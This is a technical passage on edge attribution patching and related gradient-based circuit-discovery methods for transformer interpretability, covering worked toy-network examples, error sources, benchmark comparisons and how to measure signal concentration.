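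One backward pass is enough for all edges because the gradient depends only on the receiving node. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backward from the metric and computes the gradient at every node's input. At head level, GPT-2 small has 157 nodes that send output and 445 inputs that receive it: a query, key and value input for each of 144 heads, one for each of 12 MLPs, and one for the final output. All 32,491 scores come from these 157 differences and 445 gradients. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*, the post that first set out the edge-level score, that a single matrix multiplication can compute the dot products for all pairs.

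EAP requires the gradient at the input of $v$, not the gradient of the residual stream at that point, which includes the influence of every other component that reads from the stream. Nanda suggests imagining that we clone the stream just before $v$, let only $v$ read the clone, and take the gradient with respect to the clone. In practice, software either gives each node its own copy of the input or takes the gradient at, for example, a head's query vector and works backwards through the matrix that produced it. Layer normalisation complicates the second option, and Nanda handled it by treating the normalisation factor as a constant.

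*How To Do Patching Fast* gets the same score by attaching a mask value $m$ to each edge, so that the edge carries $z_u^{\text{cl}} + m(z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})$. The edge is clean at $m = 0$ and fully corrupted at $m = 1$. The EAP score is the derivative of the metric with respect to $m$ at $m = 0$. EAP therefore estimates the effect of fully corrupting the edge from the effect of corrupting it by a tiny amount, as if the effect grew in proportion to $m$.

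### A network small enough to check by hand

This example uses a network in which every vector is a single number. The input is $x$, node A outputs $a = 2x$, and node B takes $x$ and $a$ as inputs and outputs $b = (x + a)^2$. The metric is $x + a + b$. The clean input is $x = 1$ and the corrupted input is $x = 0$.

In the clean run, $a = 2$, B's input is 3, $b = 9$ and the metric is 12. In the corrupted run, all of these are 0. The differences (corrupted minus clean) are therefore $-1$ for $x$, $-2$ for $a$ and $-9$ for $b$.

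We compute the gradients backwards from the output. The metric is a plain sum, so its gradient at the output's input is 1. B squares its input, which is 3, so the gradient at B's input is $2 \times 3 = 6$. A's output affects the metric at rate 1 directly and at rate 6 through B, for a total of 7. A doubles its input, so the gradient at A's input is $2 \times (1 + 6) = 14$.

| Edge | Difference | Gradient at receiving input | EAP score | Exact effect |
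|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ → A | −1 | 14 | −14 | −10 |
| $x$ → B | −1 | 6 | −6 | −5 |
| A → B | −2 | 6 | −12 | −8 |
| $x$ → output | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A → output | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B → output | −9 | 1 | −9 | −9 |

The three edges into the output have no error, because the metric is linear in what they carry. The errors all come from B. If its input changes from 3 to $3 + \delta$, its output changes by $6\delta + \delta^2$. EAP keeps only the first term, so its error grows with the square of the change. For $x$ → B, $\delta$ is $-1$ and the missing term is 1, which is the difference between EAP's estimate of $-6$ and the actual change of $-5$. For A → B, $\delta$ is $-2$ and the missing term is 4.

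EAP's score for the edge $x$ → A is also off by 4, even though A is linear. Corrupting this edge changes $a$ from 2 to 0, which lowers the metric by 2 directly and by 8 through B. EAP estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the effect through B as 12. A nonlinear component anywhere downstream of an edge can therefore cause an error in that edge's score.

Using the metric's gradient with respect to the stream, instead of B's own input, would have produced a different mistake. After A has written to the stream, that gradient is 7 because both B and the output read the stream, so the edge A → B would have scored $-14$ instead of $-12$.

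The scores also depend on the direction of the patch. Nanda's original formula estimates the effect of copying clean activations into the corrupted run, using the gradient from the corrupted run. Here that gradient is 0 at the input of B, because a square is flat at 0. Both edges into B would score 0, although copying in their clean values would raise the metric by 1 and 4. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses such cases by averaging gradients at points between the two runs.

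### What the scores add up to

The exact effects in the table sum to $-35$ and the EAP scores to $-44$, but corrupting the whole input lowers the metric by only 12. Much of the excess comes from counting the same effect more than once, since an effect that travels from $x$ through A and B to the output adds to the scores of three edges. Only the edges into the output sum to $-12$. A set of edges with 80% of the total score therefore does not necessarily carry 80% of the effect. The route $x$ → A → B → output has 35 of the 44 points of EAP score, but keeping only those three edges clean gives a metric of 4, a third of the full 12.

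EAP scores add up exactly across granularities. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the gradient at the block's input is the sum of the gradients at its heads' query, key and value inputs. So the score of an edge between two attention blocks in GPT-2 small is the sum of the scores of the 432 head-level edges it contains. A researcher who has scored the head-level graph can add up those scores to get the sublayer graph's scores, without running the model again.

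Exact effects do not have this property. In the example, corrupting $x$ → B alone changes the metric by $-5$ and corrupting A → B alone changes it by $-8$, but corrupting both changes it by $-9$. Merging the two edges into one would therefore give an effect of $-9$ by exact patching and $-18$ by EAP.

The EAP sums also hold only if the scores keep their signs. Taking absolute values before adding the scores stops opposite scores from cancelling, as it does with sums over token positions.

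Combining edge scores into node scores raises a similar issue. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores a unit by summing the absolute scores of all edges that enter or leave it. In the small network, this gives 28 for A and 27 for B, whereas corrupting either node's output changes the metric by only 10 or 9. The sum counts each edge once for its sender and once for its receiver, and it tends to favour units with many edges.

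### The algorithm

EAP runs on a set of prompt pairs. The two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every node at every position.
2. Run the clean prompt, save the same outputs and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric to get the gradient at every node's input.
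4. For every edge and every position, take the dot product of the sender's difference and the receiver's gradient.
5. Sum over positions, so that each edge has one score per prompt pair.
6. Average over prompt pairs.
7. Rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$.
8. Remove every node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, along with its remaining edges, and repeat until no such node is left. The input and the output stay.

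Step 6 involves the same choice about signs, since an edge may help on one prompt and hurt on another.

Step 7 ranks edges by absolute score, which keeps edges that work against the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing only the edges with the most helpful scores would produce a circuit that performs better on the task but leaves out components that matter because they lower the model's performance.

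The small network shows why step 8 is necessary. The two highest absolute EAP scores belong to $x$ → A and A → B. With $k = 2$, only these edges are selected, so B has no outgoing edge and step 8 removes it together with A → B. A then has no outgoing edge either, so step 8 removes A and $x$ → A, leaving an empty circuit. With $k = 3$, B → output is also selected and completes the route from $x$ to the output. A circuit's final size can therefore be much smaller than $k$, and a high-scoring edge may be removed because the edge that should carry its signal onwards scored slightly too low to be selected.

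Hanna and colleagues avoided some of this by building circuits with a greedy search, which chooses edges one at a time instead of taking the highest-ranked ones. They report that this gave more faithful circuits. Cheng and colleagues also used a greedy procedure for their steering circuits, after scoring a graph of whole sublayers with EAP-IG. Two studies may therefore report circuits of different sizes even if they start from identical scores.

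### Time and memory

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small exactly would take roughly 8,000 times as much. For patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to exact patching, because one can patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter.

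EAP's dot products add computation on top of the passes, and their number grows with the number of edges. In GPT-2 small they take about 25 million multiplications per token, far fewer than a forward pass. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so the dot products take about 20 billion multiplications per token, more than a forward pass through its 13 billion parameters. The dot products still take far less computation than 3.88 million forward passes, but counting only the passes underestimates how much computation EAP needs on large models.

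Memory is often the tighter limit. The software has to store a difference vector for every sending node at every position of every prompt in the batch. At head level, this takes about 120,000 numbers per token for GPT-2 small, or roughly half a megabyte at 32-bit precision. For CodeLlama-13B it takes about 8.4 million, so a single 1,000-token prompt would fill about 17 gigabytes even at 16-bit precision. The gradients take less memory because the software can multiply each one with the stored differences as soon as the backward pass produces it, then discard it.

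Coarser units reduce memory use, since the sublayer graph of GPT-2 small has 25 senders instead of 157. Smaller batches also help, because the average over prompt pairs can be accumulated across batches.

### The 2023 comparison with ACDC

Nanda called the edge-level method "direct attribution path patching" and tried it on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Few pairs of heads had large scores, and the highest-scoring pairs included some of the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. He recommended using the method to generate hypotheses and checking the highest scores by exact patching. This check catches unimportant edges with high scores but not important edges with low scores, so missing an important edge is the worse mistake.

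Syed and colleagues turned the score into an algorithm they named edge attribution patching and compared it with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. They ran the comparison on the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks in GPT-2 small, and on a Docstring task in a four-layer model without MLPs. The Docstring task gives the model a Python function whose documentation describes some of its arguments, and the model has to name the next one. Researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand for each task, and Syed and colleagues treated those circuits as the correct answers.

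They varied $k$ for EAP and the deletion threshold for ACDC. At each setting they measured the share of the reference circuit's edges the method found (the true-positive rate) and the share of all other edges it wrongly included (the false-positive rate). Plotting one rate against the other gives a ROC curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. EAP had the largest area on the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks, while ACDC did best on Docstring when it used KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions shift.

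EAP could not use KL divergence as its metric. In the unpatched clean run, the divergence between the model's predictions and themselves is 0, its minimum. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge would have scored 0. Syed and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference.

On the Mary-and-John task, the scores separated the reference circuit from the rest fairly well. Syed and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.14 for edges in the circuit and 0.008 for edges outside it, and only six outside edges scored beyond ±0.25. As expected, edges from the heads that copy the correct name to the output mostly had negative scores, since corrupting them hurts the answer, and edges from the heads that suppress that name mostly had positive ones. Scores for edges from heads earlier in the chain centred on zero, although the explanation found by hand also relies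 on those heads.

EAP beat ACDC even though it only approximates patching, which ACDC does exactly, and its scores matched exact patching only loosely on Docstring. This may be because the two methods measure different things. EAP scores each edge with everything else in its clean state, whereas ACDC tests an edge after deleting others. ACDC's result can therefore depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues saw on one of their tasks.

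ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which overstates how much computation EAP saves. ACDC is still slow enough to make EAP attractive as a first filter. On Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) takes the same approach but replaces ACDC with edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to drop.

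Agreement with hand-found circuits is an imperfect test. Conmy and colleagues, who used it before Syed and colleagues did, warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. A method would therefore lose points for finding a real edge that the original researchers overlooked. The test also can't be applied to behaviours that nobody has explained yet, where an automatic method would be most useful.

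The reference circuits also depend on choices about the graph. Wang and colleagues described 26 heads and did not intervene on MLPs, but the version of their circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for scoring has 1,041 edges. Someone had to decide how to convert the described heads and roles into edges, including edges for effects that may have travelled through MLPs.

The ROC curve can also make a poor circuit look good, because the reference circuit is such a small part of the graph. In GPT-2 small, a false-positive rate of 3% means more than 900 wrong edges, almost as many as the reference circuit contains. In one ACDC run on Greater-Than, all 68 selected edges were in the hand-found circuit, but that alone does not show that they are enough to produce the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test a circuit's faithfulness directly, since a large overlap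 with a known circuit does not guarantee it.

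## Correcting the errors of gradient scores

EAP estimates the metric along a straight line from the clean run towards the corrupted run, but the metric actually follows a curve. Syed and colleagues checked how much this matters on the Docstring task, whose model is small enough for exact patching. A linear fit of the exact effects against the gradient scores had an R² of 0.27, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the effects. The slope was 0.531, from which they infer that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

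That inference is doubtful. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The exact effects therefore varied about as widely as the estimates, and the slope is low because the gradient method assigned many scores to the wrong edges. A histogram of gradient scores can resemble that of the exact effects even when the scores rank the edges poorly.

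### Four causes of error

**Saturation.** A softmax or an activation function can be almost flat at the clean point and steep further along. An edge with a large exact effect can then get a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. Suppose a token's attention score is 6 above the rest in the clean run and 6 below in the corrupted run. Its attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, but the slope at the clean point is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is $12 \times 0.0025 = 0.03$.

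**Curvature.** Even a gradient that is far from zero may change between the clean and corrupted values, as it does for node B in the small network above. The score then usually has the right sign but the wrong size. Syed and colleagues took the edges for which EAP was furthest off and moved each one gradually from one value to the other. The metric followed a concave curve, so the tangent at the clean end overshot.

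**Cancellation.** A node can help the answer directly and hurt it through a later component. If the direct effect is $+10$ and the indirect effect is $-9$, the total is $+1$. A gradient that overestimates the indirect effect by 10% gives $-9.9$, so the estimated total falls to $+0.1$. Scores affected by cancellation are low and change a lot after a small change to the prompt or the gradient. Scoring edges removes part of this problem, because a node's direct effect on the output gets its own edge. However, the score of an edge into $v$ still sums all of $v$'s downstream effects, which can also cancel.

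KL divergence from the clean run has zero gradient at that run, so using it as the metric makes all EAP scores zero, as described above. This failure is easy to spot unless rounding errors leave tiny nonzero scores, which software will rank like any others.

### Averaging gradients between the two runs

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, keeps the activation difference from EAP but averages the gradient over $m$ points:

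$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v} \right|_{e^{*} + \frac{k}{m}(e^{\text{cl}} - e^{*})}.$$

Here $e^{\text{cl}}$ and $e^{*}$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The method blends only these embeddings, and the model computes all later activations as usual, so one forward and one backward pass per point give the gradients for all edges. The points include the clean run ($k = m$) but not the corrupted one, and setting $m = 1$ gives ordinary EAP. KL divergence becomes usable as a metric because the blended points contribute to the score, even though the clean point contributes nothing.

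In the small network, the input moves from 0 to 1. When the input is $t$, B's input is $3t$ and the gradient there is $6t$, which averages 3 over the path. The gradient at A's input is $2(1 + 6t)$, which averages 8. The table compares the resulting scores with the effects of exact patches in both directions. The last column shows the effect of copying a clean value into the corrupted run, with its sign reversed.

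| Edge | EAP | Integrated gradients | Exact, corrupting the edge in the clean run | Exact, restoring it in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ → A | −14 | −8 | −10 | −6 |
| $x$ → B | −6 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| A → B | −12 | −6 | −8 | −4 |
| $x$ → output | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A → output | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B → output | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Each integrated score lies halfway between the two exact effects, because B's output is a quadratic function of its input. If we compare both methods with patches in the clean run, integrated gradients are therefore more accurate than EAP for two of the three difficult edges, but less accurate for $x$ → B, where EAP is off by 1 and integrated gradients are off by 2.

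The integrated scores also balance at every node. The edges into B sum to $-9$, which is also the score of the edge out of it, whereas EAP gave the edges into B a total of $-18$. In a real network the balance is only approximate, because EAP-IG multiplies the whole activation difference by an average gradient. A stricter method, conductance, multiplies each small step in the activation by the gradient at that step. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared node-level versions of EAP-IG and conductance and found that they agreed closely.

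Hanna and colleagues use five points. In the small network this gives an average gradient of 3.6 at B instead of 3, because the points lie closer to the clean end. They tested up to 50 points on three tasks, and any number above two gave circuits with similarly high faithfulness. The original work on integrated gradients recommends far more points, from 20 to 300. One explanation they offer for the difference is that the clean and corrupted prompts are much more alike than, say, a photograph and the black image that vision researchers compare it with.

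Including both the clean and corrupted runs may matter more than the path between them. A baseline that averages only the gradients from those two runs did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks in GPT-2 small, and worse on subject-verb agreement. Another variant, which blends node activations instead of embeddings, performed about as well as EAP-IG but needs $m$ passes for every sublayer, so it takes far more compute in deep models.

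EAP-IG's improvement over EAP varied by task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared during pruning. EAP had missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, and nothing else worked without that edge. On naming countries from their capitals, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every size. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patches passed 0.8.

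The correlation between EAP-IG scores and exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than for EAP. However, when the researchers compared the rankings of all edges, EAP agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG did. EAP-IG mainly improves the scores of the few dozen most important edges. This helps in finding a circuit, but a claim about how a signal is distributed, such as that the rest of the network carries little of it, also depends on thousands of low scores being accurate.

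### Recomputing attention and dropping gradients

AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, repairs saturation and cancellation separately. To score a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys and recomputes the softmax exactly. It then multiplies the change in attention weights by the gradient at those weights:

$$\text{score}(q) = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

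Only the computation after the attention weights still relies on a linear estimate. In the sigmoid example, the method would use the true fall of 0.995 instead of the gradient estimate of 0.03. Keys take more work because each key affects the attention of every later token, but an efficient implementation handles all queries and keys using less compute than two forward passes.

AtP* addresses cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, blocking a layer on the indirect route reveals the direct effect. The final score averages the absolute values of these estimates, with a small correction for the node's own layer.

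The evidence that GradDrop works for this reason is mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined three nodes whose scores GradDrop had improved drastically. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect. In the Pythia-12B example, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from recomputing the softmax.

Both repairs also work for edges but take more compute than they do for nodes. A query edge changes only one sender's contribution to the query, so each sender needs its own softmax. GPT-2 small has 144 query inputs and 10,440 edges into them, so the repair needs about 72 softmaxes per query at each token position. GradDrop produces a separate gradient at each node's input for every dropped layer, and each gradient needs its own set of dot products. Because GradDrop averages absolute values, its scores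 do not add up across granularities as signed EAP scores do.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, still uses one backward pass but changes the rules for computing gradients. As Arora and colleagues describe it, RelP treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants:

- In layer normalisation, it holds the factor that rescales the vector fixed.
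- An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. RelP holds this number fixed.
- In an MLP with a gate, where two signals multiply each other, it halves the gradient so that the product does not count twice.
- In attention, it holds the attention weights fixed.

In the small network, B squares its input, which is the same as multiplying the input by itself. Treating one factor as a constant gives a gradient of 3 instead of 6, so a single backward pass produces the same scores as integrated gradients. The scores match only because B's corrupted input is 0. If it were 1, the average gradient between the runs would be 4, but treating one factor as a constant would still give 3.

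Holding the attention weights fixed has a larger drawback, since every edge into a query or key input then scores exactly zero. RelP can therefore never show that a signal changes where heads attend. A related method, AttnLRP, lets gradients through the queries and keys and halves them at each product. Arora and colleagues found that AttnLRP ranked nodes much better than RelP.

### Learning a mask over all edges

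Even exact scores can mislead, because two edges that can stand in for each other both score zero. Edge Pruning, the method Bhaskar and colleagues used on CodeLlama-13B, avoids this by scoring edges jointly. It gives every edge a mask value $w$ between 0 and 1, so that the edge carries

$$w\, z_u + (1 - w)\, z_u^{*},$$

where $z_u$ is what the sender outputs in the current run. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while removing most edges. If two edges are interchangeable, removing one makes the other matter, and training can keep it.

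Masks have to end up near 0 or 1, or the result is a model with weakened edges instead of a circuit. Edge Pruning therefore adds random noise to each mask during training, stretches the result slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and cuts off the excess. Many masks then land exactly on 0 or 1. A second term in the loss pushes the share of removed edges, $s$, towards a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

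Training adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as well, raising the penalty while the target is unmet. The researcher sets the number of edges in the circuit in advance by choosing $t$. The size of a single pruned circuit is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated a signal is. To measure concentration, one has to train masks for several targets and see where performance breaks down.

The hybrid framework above prunes only from the edges that EAP kept, so it cannot recover an edge that EAP discarded by mistake, such as one into a saturated head.

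### What the benchmark rewards

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare such methods. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of model and task. The tasks include the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks all nodes or edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It corrupts everything outside each circuit and measures faithfulness, which is the share of the logit-difference gap between the two runs that the circuit preserves. The main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of nodes or edges in the circuit.

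In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that their method, Matryoshka attribution, led the edge-level leaderboard with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Like Edge Pruning, it learns masks, but it trains one set of scores for all circuit sizes. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of units to keep.
2. Add the same constant to every score and pass the results through a sigmoid, choosing the constant so that the resulting masks sum to $k$.
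3. Run the model with these masks, so that units with low scores mostly take their corrupted values.
4. Compute the loss and update the scores by gradient descent.

A unit's mask can only rise as $k$ grows, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones, and the scores form a single ranking. The first update is, on average, a form of integrated gradients that gives most weight to points halfway between the runs. Later updates differ because the method takes its gradients in a run that the other units' scores have already changed.

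The table gives average CPR on the validation set and the number of backward passes per task, both from Arora and colleagues. Expected gradients uses one random point between the runs for each prompt pair instead of several fixed points. "Pruning" means node pruning in the first half of the table and Edge Pruning in the second.

| Method | Node-level CPR | Backward passes | Edge-level CPR | Backward passes |
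|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean run only | 0.46 | 100–1,000 | – | – |
| RelP | 0.72 | 100–1,000 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 500–5,000 | 1.56 | 500–5,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 1,000–10,000 | 1.61 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 100–1,000 | 1.59 | 100–1,000 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 100–1,000 | – | – |
| Pruning | 1.35 | 3,000 | 2.53 | 5,000 |
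| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 500 | 6.59 | 5,000 |

Going from five to ten points raises the score of integrated gradients from 0.82 to 1.30 at node level but adds only 0.05 at edge level, which fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that five points are enough for edges. Expected gradients do about as well as integrated gradients with ten points and need a tenth of the passes, so there is little reason to use many fixed points at either level.

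Learned masks have a much larger advantage at edge level than at node level, but not on every model. Edge Pruning beat integrated gradients on nine of the 12 combinations and lost on all three that use Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka attribution needs only 500 backward passes to lead at node level, and 5,000 passes raise its score there to 2.30. Its edge-level result also takes 5,000 passes, but each requires more computation because the model has to apply a mask to every edge.

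AtP* gained almost nothing over ordinary attribution patching here. On the eight combinations for which Arora and colleagues report both methods, the scores differ by at most 0.03. This may partly reflect the metric, since AtP* ranks nodes by absolute effect and so keeps those that oppose the behaviour.

Leaving such units out raises a method's CPR. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Matryoshka attribution scores 10.59 at edge level, which means that its circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, produce more than ten times the full model's effect. The effect is this large because the circuits leave out edges that reduce the model's preference for the correct name, so they describe what the model does poorly. Masking edges also allows finer removal than masking nodes, since it can cut one harmful connection and keep the rest of the head. The increase from 2.06 to 6.59 is therefore not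 good evidence that edges locate the signal better.

The score also depends mostly on large circuits. Because the area is computed on a linear scale, circuits with 50% to 100% of the units account for half of it, and circuits with under 1% account for less than a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues point out both flaws and propose a second metric, compactness, which averages how often the circuit prefers the correct answer over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for much more. Matryoshka attribution's large lead on CPR mostly disappears on compactness, which is more informative about concentration. Depending on the units, the method either beats integrated gradients or comes close behind.

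Exact patching, which corrupts one node at a time, has an average CPR of about 1.15 on this benchmark, below AttnLRP and expected gradients, although it takes between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes. A method can therefore rank highly without estimating individual effects well, because CPR tests groups of units and exact patching tests each one alone.

The choice of method can also change where the signal appears to be. Arora and colleagues found that weak gradient methods gave largely the same results as Matryoshka attribution for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. Concluding that MLPs carry little of a signal from clean-run gradients alone is therefore risky.

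Matryoshka scores also do not measure what share of an effect a unit carries. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so only the order and the differences between scores matter.

### Learning from other circuits and from paraphrases

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) departs further from EAP. It trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to recognise circuit edges. For each edge, the network receives the activations from both runs and the gradients from the clean run. It learns from models with known circuits and then scores the edges of new models, instead of starting afresh for each task.

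Their argument for using the graph is that edges into the same node interact. If two edges change a node's input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at that input, then the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

$$\Delta_1^\top Q\, \Delta_2.$$

In the small network, the second derivative at B's input is 2 and the changes are $-1$ and $-2$, so the interaction is $+4$. Corrupting both edges into B therefore lowers the metric by 9 rather than $5 + 8 = 13$. A method that gives each edge one independent score cannot represent this term.

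The network's median area under the ROC curve was 0.946 on 16 model-task pairs it had not seen. The median was still 0.926 when the researchers removed all connections between edges, so most of the performance came from the features of individual edges. Scores varied between pairs by more than this difference, with the middle half ranging from 0.841 to 0.980. All the models were semi-synthetic, meaning the researchers trained them to contain a particular circuit. Ordinary language models have no such known circuits to train on, and it is unclear whether the network would work on them.

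Gradient spectral analysis, the main proposal in *Beyond Patching*, doesn't use corrupted prompts. It takes gradients with respect to the model's weights, averages them over several paraphrases of each prompt, and stacks the averages for many prompts into a matrix. Within each attention or MLP block, a singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which these gradients vary, and the method keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the gradients' squared size. It scores each unit by multiplying the unit's share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights, by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way.

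On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the paper reports results similar to or better than those of EAP and its variants. On the Mary-and-John task, the ten heads that the method scored highest in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. These results are node-level, because the method scores attention heads and MLP weight matrices but not edges. It also leaves out each head's query and key weights. Its scores are weak evidence of concentration, because neither factor depends on the size of the gradients, so a block with tiny but consistent gradients can score as high as one with large gradients.

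### Checking the scores before describing their spread

Researchers who want to say how a signal is spread through a model need reasonable estimates for weak edges as well as strong ones. Nanda's check of the highest scores is not enough for this, so one should also sample from the middle and bottom of the ranking:

1. Divide the edges by absolute score, for example into the top 100, the next 2,400 and the remaining 30,000 or so in GPT-2 small. Draw about 100 from each group at random. Take a separate sample of low-scoring query and key edges, where saturation is most likely.
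2. Patch each sampled edge exactly, with the same prompt pairs and metric as before. For EAP scores, corrupt the edge in the clean run. For EAP-IG, patch in both directions and average the effects, since its scores tend to lie between the two.
3. Compare signs and sizes within each group. A good overall correlation can come from a handful of strong edges.
4. Multiply each group's average absolute effect by the number of edges in the group, and use these totals to describe the spread.

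With 100 prompt pairs, patching 300 edges takes 30,000 forward passes, compared with more than three million for the whole graph.

The last step can overturn a conclusion. Suppose the top 100 edges have an average effect of 0.05, or 5 in total, and the gradient estimates an average of 0.00002 for the bottom 30,000, or 0.6 in total. Ignoring the middle group, the top edges seem to account for 89% of the total effect. If exact patches show that the bottom edges really average 0.0002, their total is 6 and the top edges' share falls to 45%. The effect of each bottom edge is still tiny, and the ranking may not have changed.

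A random sample can also miss rare but strong edges. If none of 100 randomly sampled low-scoring edges has a large effect, up to 3% of the group could still have one at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 900 edges out of 30,000. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of low-scoring nodes together and use the results to statistically bound how large any missed effect could be. The same method works for edges. A large effect from a subset shows that the scores were too low somewhere in it, and repeatedly halving the subset can help to find where. A small effect is weaker evidence because effects within a subset can cancel, so the test needs many different subsets.

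## Comparing concentration at different granularities

Moving from sublayers to heads increases the number of units and can reveal contributions that cancelled each other inside a block. The usual measures of concentration respond differently to these changes, so one may rise while another falls on the same data, even when the attribution scores are perfectly accurate.

### When scores add up

Signed EAP scores add up from head-level edges to sublayer edges, as described above, and a similar rule connects edges with nodes. The output of a node $u$ is part of the input of every later node $v$ that reads it, so the gradient at $u$'s output is the sum of the gradients at those inputs:

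$$\sum_v \text{score}(u,v) = (z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})^\top \sum_v \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{in}_v} = (z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_u}.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient estimate for patching the whole node. In the small network above, A's outgoing edges score −12 and −2, and scoring A as a node gives the same total, $-2 \times 7 = -14$. The sum of a node's incoming edge scores can differ from the node's score, as it does for B. The same kind of sum works below the level of a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scores a head by adding the signed contributions of every entry of its output at every token position.

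These rules hold only if all the scores come from the same gradients. EAP-IG scores add up in the same way if both levels use the same points between the two runs. Head-level scores from one method need not agree with sublayer scores from another. One also has to add the head-level scores before discarding any of them, since the 1,000 highest-scoring head-level edges do not sum to the sublayer scores.

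With integrated gradients, the scores of the edges leaving the input also sum to the change in the metric when the whole input is corrupted. In the small network, the edges leaving $x$ have integrated scores of −8, −3 and −1, and the metric changes by their sum, −12. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) rely on this property in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* when they add the scores of word fragments to get scores for whole words.

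Exact patching effects do not add up this way, because units can interact, as the two edges into B do. A researcher using exact patching therefore has to patch a whole attention block at once to learn its effect.

The absolute scores of a block's heads need not sum to the block's absolute score. Heads with scores of opposite sign cancel in the block's score, so the total absolute score either grows or stays the same as the units become finer.

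### One set of scores at two granularities

Suppose four heads in the same attention block have edges to a later node with scores of +5, −4, +1 and 0, and an MLP has an edge to that node with a score of +3. A positive score means the edge supports the behaviour.

At the sublayer level, the attention block scores $5 - 4 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and the MLP scores 3, so the MLP leads with 60% of the total. At the head level, the absolute scores sum to 13 and the heads account for 10 of that, so attention leads with 77%.

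The effective number of units changes too. It is the squared sum of the absolute scores divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{(2+3)^2}{2^2+3^2} = \frac{25}{13} \approx 1.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{(5+4+1+0+3)^2}{5^2+4^2+1^2+0^2+3^2} = \frac{169}{51} \approx 3.3$$

The signal is more distributed at head level by this number, but more concentrated there as a share of units. The value of 3.3 is 66% of the five units in the fine graph, while 1.9 is 96% of the two units in the coarse graph.

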